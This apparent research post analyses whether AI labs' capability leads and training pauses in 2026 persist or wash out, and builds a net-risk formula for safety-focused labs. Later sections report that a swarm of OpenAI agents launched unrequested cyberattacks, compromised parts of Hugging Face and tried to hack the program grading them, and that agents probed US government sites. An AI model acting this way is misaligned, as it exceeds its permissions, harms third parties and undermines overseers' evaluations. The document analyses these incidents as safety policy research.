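Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It scored about 5.8 AECI points above the line through the company's earlier best models. That line rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of it. Nine days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about one point above the same line, within the margin of error.

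One commenter argued that Opus 4.7 showed Mythos had done little to speed up Anthropic's research. But Opus 4.7 came out nine days after Mythos was announced, which left very little time for one model to improve the other, even if Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos for a while before the announcement. Opus 4.7 also doesn't show that the frontier had returned to its old path, because it was a smaller model and Mythos still scored higher. A company can release a cheaper model on the old trend while its best model stays well above it.

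Evidence of a return to the old trend would have to come from the best models. At the old pace, Anthropic would have reached Mythos's score in September 2026, so a complete return would have meant no clearly better model before then. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose at nearly twice their earlier rate through October, which points against a return. 机器之心 reports that the company's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November, and that the last is significantly more capable than Fable 5.2, the best Claude model on sale. The smaller models soon departed from the old trend as well. On Epoch AI's public index, the Opus range rose from 155.9 in April to 161.6 in July, or about 21 points a year.

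The remaining dispute is whether Mythos was a jump, the start of a steeper trend, or both. With so few models, the answer depends on where one places the break in the trend. Anthropic calculated in April that its pace had risen 1.86-fold if the break came at Opus 4.5, and 4.28-fold if it came one model later, at Opus 4.6.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways after METR published its assessment. METR had fitted a steeper line with no jump. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits quite well. If Mythos took ten weeks to start affecting later models, the figure becomes 1.69. dprkay's own best guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

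Even in the jump-and-slope version, the gap between Anthropic's progress and its earlier trend grows over time. But if part of the rise since October 2025 was a one-off jump, extending METR's trend line into 2027 would overstate progress.

Fitted without Mythos, dprkay's line for the Opus models rises by almost 35 points a year. This can't last long, because the Opus models would soon overtake the Mythos line, which rises by 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suggests that Anthropic was partly catching up with itself by distilling Mythos into smaller models. If so, the gain spread within the company much as gains spread between companies.

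We can't be sure what caused the original jump. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic said in April that it could confidently attribute the gains it had identified to human research, not help from AI, but it kept the details secret. One outside researcher guessed that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations to train, which would make it mainly a product of scale. Anthropic later disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than a tenth of that, which makes the guess less likely, though Mythos could be an exception. Hiring may also have contributed. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers METR quotes, two mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor.

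Anthropic's old trend line also differs from the field's. Fable 5 was the first Claude model to set a record on the public index since o1's release, but it was only half a point, or about two weeks of progress, above Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had come within a point of that score in April, so much of the apparent leap on Anthropic's own chart was catching up with OpenAI. Mythos Preview has no score in these data. If it was already as capable as Fable 5 in April, it was about three points above the field's trend, or two and a half months ahead, which would be half the lead estimated from Anthropic's own line.

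### OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Cotra and Denain fitted two lines to the figures. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left out an unreleased model, whose loss is lower still.

This break looks very different from the one in 2024. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, despite being almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the second stage of training, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At the frontier's recent pace, that gap represents more than a year and a half of progress.

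METR's figures could mean that OpenAI has become much better at pretraining. Under standard scaling laws, the loss should fall more slowly over time, because each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute. On seeing the data, a METR employee said that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than having more of it. AI may have helped with this. But Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms, discovered with help from AI, could come as early as 2027. The drop in loss in 2026 came before any such burst, so AI may have contributed less to it.

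gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR should have included a simpler explanation. OpenAI had tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then released a model with the code name Spud in about March 2026, close to the break in METR's chart, and its co-founder Greg Brockman described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the ordinary improvements its researchers had found in the meantime, and then trained a few larger models on computing power it had been unable to use. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

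Catching up could produce the whole break without any lasting change in speed. gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra, the last released model in the data. Six months at the new pace lowers the loss by about 0.078. Averaged over those months and the two stalled years before them, that is 0.031 a year, only 1.4 times the average of 0.022 a year that METR measured for 2022 to 2025. That average includes the stall, so OpenAI's normal pace was probably higher than 0.022.

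If gw is right, this is a good example of progress returning to its trend. The improvements and chips that OpenAI couldn't use during the stall formed an overhang, so a two-year stall set its pretraining back by much less than two years. By the same logic, a lab that gets ahead in pretraining could lose much of its lead. But the example involves one input at one company, and OpenAI kept improving its models by other means during the stall.

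Hardware is another possible cause. Models with several trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) are practical only if a company has suitable machines to run them for customers. One commenter argued that Google and Anthropic had such machines by late 2025, while OpenAI had to wait for enough of Nvidia's newer systems in 2026. If so, the date of the break would depend partly on when hardware was delivered, which would make it calendar-driven.

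Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in response, allows a limited comparison. If the break came only from OpenAI's failed attempts, other labs shouldn't show one. Anthropic's unreleased November model has a sharply lower loss than its predecessors, according to 机器之心, which suggests a more general cause. But three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss between June 2024 and February 2025, so Anthropic may also have had a flat period to recover from.

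The break could also be partly a measurement error. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, worries that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, because OpenAI admits using only a small amount of text. OpenAI also may not have corrected for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how its models split text into fragments. That change came too early to cause a break in 2026, but it made the fragments longer and so harder to predict, which could have hidden some progress in 2024. The early line would then be too flat, and the true acceleration less than sevenfold.

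Neither the ECI nor METR's own index, MCI, sped up in early 2026 as the loss did, which is the oddest feature of the break. MCI appears in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which covers the skills most useful for AI research. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. Models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning. The loss measures how well a model guesses the next fragment of text without reasoning first, whereas most benchmarks let it reason at length. A model that guesses better but gains less from reasoning could have a much lower loss and only a slightly higher score. METR offers this as a hypothesis, in a note it reviewed less thoroughly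 than its usual reports.

Between 2024 and 2026, OpenAI first improved its scores with hardly any change in loss, and later improved its loss without a comparable change in how fast its scores rose. One possible explanation is that labs draw on different sources of progress in turn, with reinforcement learning driving the frontier while pretraining was stuck, and pretraining contributing more once easy gains from reinforcement learning became scarcer. If so, the frontier's straight line since 2024 consists of several separate gains, and its steadiness doesn't show how long any one of them lasted.

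### Comparisons with a world without the lab

None of these earlier trend lines shows what would have happened without the lab, because its own earlier models helped set them. A slightly better comparison removes one lab's models from the data. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to show how long it took any other company to match each of several OpenAI records.

| OpenAI model | Released | Score | First rival to match it | Delay in months |
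|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 7.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1.5 |

Without OpenAI's models, the public frontier would usually have been three or four months behind. The seven-month figure for o3 is misleading, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3's score in July 2025. Small revisions to Epoch AI's scores can also change which lab leads. Google briefly led in February 2026 on another version of the scores, but not on the one used here.

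The delays don't grow over time, though they would have if OpenAI's early gains had compounded for OpenAI alone. But this is weak evidence about whether a speed-up persists, because rivals had learned from o1 by the time they built the models in the lower rows, and the delays don't measure how much time that saved them.

Removing Anthropic's models instead doesn't change the public frontier from September 2024 until June 2026. After that, the best remaining score is less than a point lower, which is equivalent to about three weeks of progress. This comparison doesn't account for models Anthropic didn't release, any pressure it put on rivals, or its particular strength in programming.

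Non-reasoning models kept improving at about 6 points a year until GPT-4.5 in February 2025, which gives a rough estimate of the pace of progress without the new method. That estimate is probably too low, because labs were already moving people and chips to reasoning. The comparison ends with GPT-4.5 because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model.

Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks could provide a cleaner test. Most jumps have no clear starting point, but this delay has a public date and a minimum length, and rivals have made no matching promise. The delay will have persisted within the company if later Claude models are also six weeks late, and washed out if they are back on schedule after a year. Outsiders would need Anthropic's original schedule to tell which happened.

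## What each answer does to a net-risk estimate

People care how long such gains and delays last because they want to know whether a safety-motivated lab raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe. If dangerous AI arrives earlier, everyone has less time to prepare, and the lab's safety research and influence have to make up for that.

### From months to risk

A simple estimate is:

net change in risk = (months gained × persistence share × added risk per month) − risk removed

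In this example, a lab moves the frontier forward by six months, each month of earlier arrival adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and the lab's safety work and influence remove 0.3 points. The table applies these illustrative numbers to the three cases worked out earlier, in which 1.2, 2.6 or 6 months of the gain remain after three years.

| Months of the gain that remain | Persistence share | Risk added (points) | Risk removed (points) | Net change (points) |
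|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.3 | −0.18 |
| 2.6 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.3 | +0.30 |

The same lab, doing the same safety work, makes the world safer in the top row and more dangerous in the bottom row. It breaks even when the persistence share equals the risk it removes divided by the risk it would add if the whole gain lasted:

0.3 ÷ (6 × 0.1) = 0.5

If more than half of the gain lasts, the lab does net harm.

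The number of months gained matters just as much. With a gain of three months, the lab would break even only if the whole gain lasted. Anthropic's gain may be smaller still, since removing its models sets the public frontier back by only about three weeks. Those weeks would add 0.07 points even if they lasted in full. A critic who argues that Anthropic has done great harm therefore needs to show that this comparison misses most of Anthropic's effect, or that each month adds far more than 0.1 points.

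### How much risk does a month add?

Any figure for the risk per month relies on judgement, since nobody can rerun history with AI arriving a month later. One way to estimate it is to divide the benefit of a longer delay by the number of months. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if labs used it to advance alignment, but he gives no number. If the risk is 10 percent and 18 extra months would cut it by a quarter, each month reduces the risk by about 0.14 percentage points. If the risk is 20 percent and those months would halve it, each month reduces it by about 0.56 points, and the lab's break-even share falls from 0.5 to about 0.09.

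Both calculations treat every month as equally useful, but Amodei doesn't. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology with bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

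The extra year Amodei wants would therefore come while researchers already have capable models to study. If a speed-up lasts in full, those models and dangerous ones both arrive earlier by the same amount, so researchers have as long as before to study everything in between. They lose time before capable models exist, which Amodei considers worth little. Governments lose more, because passing a law or negotiating a treaty can take years whatever the models can do. On balance, moving the whole path a month earlier probably adds less risk than cutting a month from the time between today's models and dangerous ones.

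The 0.3 points of benefit is no better established. In his 2023 formula, Christiano put the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month at ten times the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. So if speeding up capabilities by a month adds 0.1 points of risk, speeding up safety research by a month removes 0.01. To remove 0.3 points through research alone, the lab would have to speed up safety research by 30 months, which is a lot for one company. If his ratio is right, most of a benefit that large would have to come from influence, for instance on laws or rivals' precautions.

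### Averaging over the uncertainty

Nobody knows the persistence share, but if the other inputs don't vary with it, only its average matters. Someone might give a 35 percent chance to a share of 0.2, a 35 percent chance to 0.43 and a 30 percent chance to 1. The average is

0.35 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.43 + 0.3 × 1 ≈ 0.52

This is just above the break-even share, so on average the lab adds slightly more risk than it removes. Yet the same person thinks the lab has a 70 percent chance of doing net good. Relying on the more likely view would be a mistake, because the harm if the gain lasts is larger than the good if it fades.

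In reality, the inputs probably do vary together. If AI-run research makes early gains last, it probably also makes the approach to the dangerous level faster, and losing a month of preparation may then matter more. Imagine two equally likely worlds. In one, the share is 0.2 and each month adds 0.05 points of risk. In the other, the share is 0.8 and each month adds 0.15 points. The averages are 0.5 and 0.1, which would put the lab exactly at break-even. But the average risk it adds is

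6 × (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.15) ÷ 2 = 0.39 points

so on average it does net harm. Multiplying the two averages misses this, because it ignores the fact that gains last longest in the world where they do most damage.

### What complete wash-out still changes

With a persistence share of 0, the formula gives no added risk. But even when a gain washes out completely, people live with the intermediate systems for longer. In the original example, the dangerous level was due 36 months after July. If a lab reaches July's level in January and the dangerous level still arrives on its original date, the interval becomes 42 months.

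In general, the interval grows by the months gained multiplied by one minus the persistence share. A fuller formula includes the value of this time:

net change in risk = G × P × H − G × (1 − P) × V − B

G is the number of months gained, P the persistence share and B the risk the lab removes. H is the risk added by moving the whole path one month earlier. V is the risk removed by each extra month between the intermediate systems and the dangerous ones, and it is negative if the extra time adds risk. The table shows the net change in risk, in percentage points, when V is 0.02 or −0.02 points.

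| Persistence share | Extra months with intermediate systems | If the extra time harms | If it makes no difference | If it helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | −0.18 | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.28 |
| 0.43 | 3.4 | +0.03 | −0.04 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.30 | +0.30 | +0.30 |

In the third row, whether the lab does net good depends on the value of the extra time. The break-even share rises to about 0.58 if the time helps and falls to about 0.38 if it does harm.

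The main reason to expect the speed-up to help is that researchers learn from real systems. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, compromised parts of the AI startup Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the incident prompted the company to isolate its research systems and monitor its agents more closely, which uses roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. The incident was also one of two reasons Amodei gave for wanting to slow down. If a warning like this comes six months earlier and AI still reaches the dangerous level on the same date, labs have six more months to act on it.

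A longer interval between the two levels also means that progress is slower on average. That fits Altman's old argument for reaching AGI before a large compute overhang builds up, so that society would face smaller jumps.

But much of the slowing comes too early to be most useful. If all growth in research effort follows the calendar, the six-month gain shrinks by 2.5 months in the first year, 1.5 in the second and 0.8 in the third. Researchers therefore get more than half of their extra time in the first year, when systems are little better than the one that arrived early. They get less than an extra month in the final year, when they could probably learn the most about the dangerous systems from the ones they have.

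Intermediate systems can also do serious harm themselves. The risk of misuse builds up for as long as people can use them, unlike the risk from a one-time transition to superintelligence. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a lab brings that ability forward, defenders have less time to fix their software, even if superintelligence arrives when it would have anyway.

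The extra months could also make competition worse. If a race starts six months earlier, companies have six more months to cut corners or grow suspicious of one another. If they become less willing to cooperate, they are less likely to agree on safeguards later.

Whether V is positive or negative probably depends on the system. Extra time with GPT-3 was fairly safe, but alignment researchers learned little from it, if Amodei is right about early models. They can learn far more from today's models, which can also do far more damage.

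### Toby Ord on arriving sooner

The formula counts catastrophic risk but leaves out the medical progress that earlier AI could bring. Many people would benefit if that progress came even a few months sooner. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors could cure just a few years later.

In *On the value of advancing progress*, Ord (2024) asks when such a speed-up is good for humanity as a whole. He imagines a burst that leaves every kind of progress a year ahead of where it would have been. On a graph of quality of life over time, the curve moves one year to the left. The total value of humanity's future is the area under the curve from now until humanity ends.

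If humanity ends on the same date as before, it skips a year at today's quality of life and gains a year at the end:

change in value = one year at the final quality of life − one year at today's

That is a large gain if life keeps getting better. But if the burst also brings humanity's end forward by a year, there is no extra year at the end:

change in value = − one year at today's quality of life

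Ord concludes that advancing progress could be good or bad depending on whether it also brings forward humanity's end, and that we know very little about whether it does. One reply is to give the distant future less weight, so that early benefits count for more. In a passage that appears in *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*, Ord objects that the case for speed would then rest on impatience and amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Even *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* accepts that his argument is powerful.

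If AI could end humanity, a lab's lasting speed-up brings forward both the benefits and the possible end. Suppose the transition to superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, whatever its date. Moving it six months earlier doesn't change that chance, so H is 0 and the net-risk formula shows no harm. But people lose an average of 0.6 months of ordinary life, or about 18 days each. In return, they have a 90 percent chance of getting the benefits six months sooner.

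A gain that washes out completely avoids most of this problem, because it brings forward the benefits of intermediate systems without bringing forward humanity's possible end. But those benefits are temporary. Progress is back on its old path by the time AI reaches the dangerous level, so humanity doesn't get the extra year at the end that makes the first of Ord's cases so valuable.

Ord suggests changing which kinds of progress come first instead of trying to speed up all of them. For a lab, that means judging safety work and capabilities work separately and asking whether it could do the safety work with less capabilities work.

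### Leading or coming second

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic's strategy is to show that careful practices are possible and get other companies to adopt them, which he calls a race to the top. He says this works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote, he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

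One of his examples is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but worries that candidates may cite the practice just to fit in at Anthropic, giving other companies a false impression of how much it matters. Mowshowitz also argues that a lab can race to the top from second place, and that Anthropic's race to superintelligence encourages others to race too.

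This suggests comparing a leading lab with the same lab in second place, as well as with a world in which it doesn't exist. Assume that the lab removes 0.3 points of risk when it leads and 0.2 when it follows closely, and that it doesn't speed up the frontier from second place. Taking the lead then removes another 0.1 points but adds 0.12 if a fifth of the lab's six-month gain lasts, so the lab should stay second. Leading increases risk relative to staying second if more than about 17% of the gain lasts, compared with 50% relative to the lab not existing. In practice, a close second also speeds up the field by putting pressure on the leader, which narrows the difference.

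The lab's benefit may wash out as well. If its influence depends entirely on its lead and fades at the same rate as the speed-up, the persistence share multiplies both the risk the lab adds (0.6 points) and the risk it removes (0.3 points). The lab then does net harm at any share above 0, so its defenders can no longer use wash-out to argue that it reduces risk overall.

Defenders of a frontier lab who argue that its speed-up washes out therefore need to point to benefits that outlast its lead. These could include a published safety method, a law, or a precaution that rivals adopt permanently. In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Amodei writes that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps across the industry. If such access became compulsory, it would continue even if Anthropic fell behind. It is harder to establish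 how much Anthropic contributed to the accord, and how much of its influence came from being at the frontier.

### If gains wash out, so may a pause

The persistence share should apply to delays as well as to gains. If only a fifth of a speed-up lasts three years, then by the same reasoning a six-week delay now makes the dangerous level only about eight days late. An estimate that assumes a lab's gains wash out but its pauses last, or the reverse, would be inconsistent.

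Anthropic used to promise such a pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risk, had set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The company had committed to pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity on the day of the change, notes that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones.

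The executive's reason is a version of the replacement argument. If rivals would soon overtake Anthropic after it paused, the pause would delay the frontier very little. The same rivals also limit how much Anthropic's participation speeds up the frontier. Anthropic can consistently say that pausing alone would achieve little and that its presence does little harm. Amodei's remark that being ahead accelerates the field makes the second claim harder to defend.

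Gains and pauses have different limits, however. A lab can push the frontier forward as far as its methods and chips allow, but a pause delays it only until the next lab catches up. If Anthropic is three weeks ahead, a six-week pause delays the frontier by at most three weeks.

The delay from a pause has less time to wash out if the pause comes shortly before AI reaches the dangerous level. If gains and delays halve every 15 months, a six-week pause three months beforehand would still delay that level by about five weeks, provided that no rival got there first. This gives a lab a reason to save its pauses until late, but only if it can tell how close the dangerous level is.

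The effect of a pause also lasts better if other labs join in. In July and August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require such a pause. Two weeks after that report, Anthropic paused some training too (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). It may have been following OpenAI's example, but it had also found less severe incidents of its own, so both companies could have been responding to the same problem.

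Even a pause that every lab joins can partly wash out, because factories keep making chips. By the earlier rough estimate, a six-week joint pause would delay later AI by three weeks.

OpenAI paused training again in September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company expected to need more pauses as AI develops. The September pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That may be true even if the pause hardly changed when later AI will arrive, since 11 days can matter to a company whose rivals are only weeks behind.

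### What Anthropic's slowdown could change

Anthropic's announcement on 30 November includes several measures that might last different lengths of time. The best known is the delay to its next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement. Investors may have expected the delay to have little lasting effect on Anthropic's position, though we can't infer why they bought from one morning's share price. The rise makes it harder to argue that a listed company can't afford even a short pause.

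The delay could reduce risk without changing any arrival date. Anthropic wants to use it to make its models harder to steal and to improve their alignment. That work could remain useful after rivals have caught up, so its effect counts in the estimate as risk the lab removes.

Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. In the earlier model of research, a one-off delay fades, but the effect of a lasting change in effort doesn't. If the world's research effort triples every year, a permanent cut of 1 percent would eventually delay later levels by about three days. The effect would be smaller if rivals hired more people in response.

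The third measure directly limits AI-run research. Nolan writes that Amodei wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. The delay to research would be shorter than the wait, because researchers could keep working with the older model. If the new model makes research 25 percent faster, they could have used it to do those 60 days of work in 48, so a 60-day wait delays research by 12 days. A 90-day wait delays it by 18 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version by about three.

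These delays would recur with every major model, and the later delays would come near the dangerous level, when there is little time for them to wash out. They would also grow as models become more useful for research. With a model that makes research four times as fast, a 60-day wait would set research back 45 days.

### Shared limits

Anthropic and OpenAI now both want rules that apply to their rivals too. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin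 (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, describes the proposal as a way to keep cautious labs from being left behind.

A binding limit could change the persistence share. If labs reach a limit in January instead of July, but nobody will have adequate safeguards until the following year, the labs wait six months longer and their early gain doesn't bring the next level forward. Some of the gain lasts if researchers use the extra time to finish the safeguards sooner, because labs can then reach the next level earlier.

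Waiting at a limit could also create an overhang. Labs would keep collecting chips and finding new methods, and could progress rapidly once the limit loosened. Loosening the limit in small steps would reduce that danger, provided each new limit still holds when labs could pass it quickly.

OpenAI suggests setting the limits by pretraining loss, which would miss much of the progress that labs make after pretraining. It also doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs comply, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without enforcement, one lab could go past the limit while the others waited, and the dangerous level would still arrive early.

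Rivals may find it hard to reach a voluntary agreement. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman discussed a joint pause with his staff in September, but that getting competitors to agree could be difficult. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. President Trump agreed in September to coordinate with China on AI safety, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".
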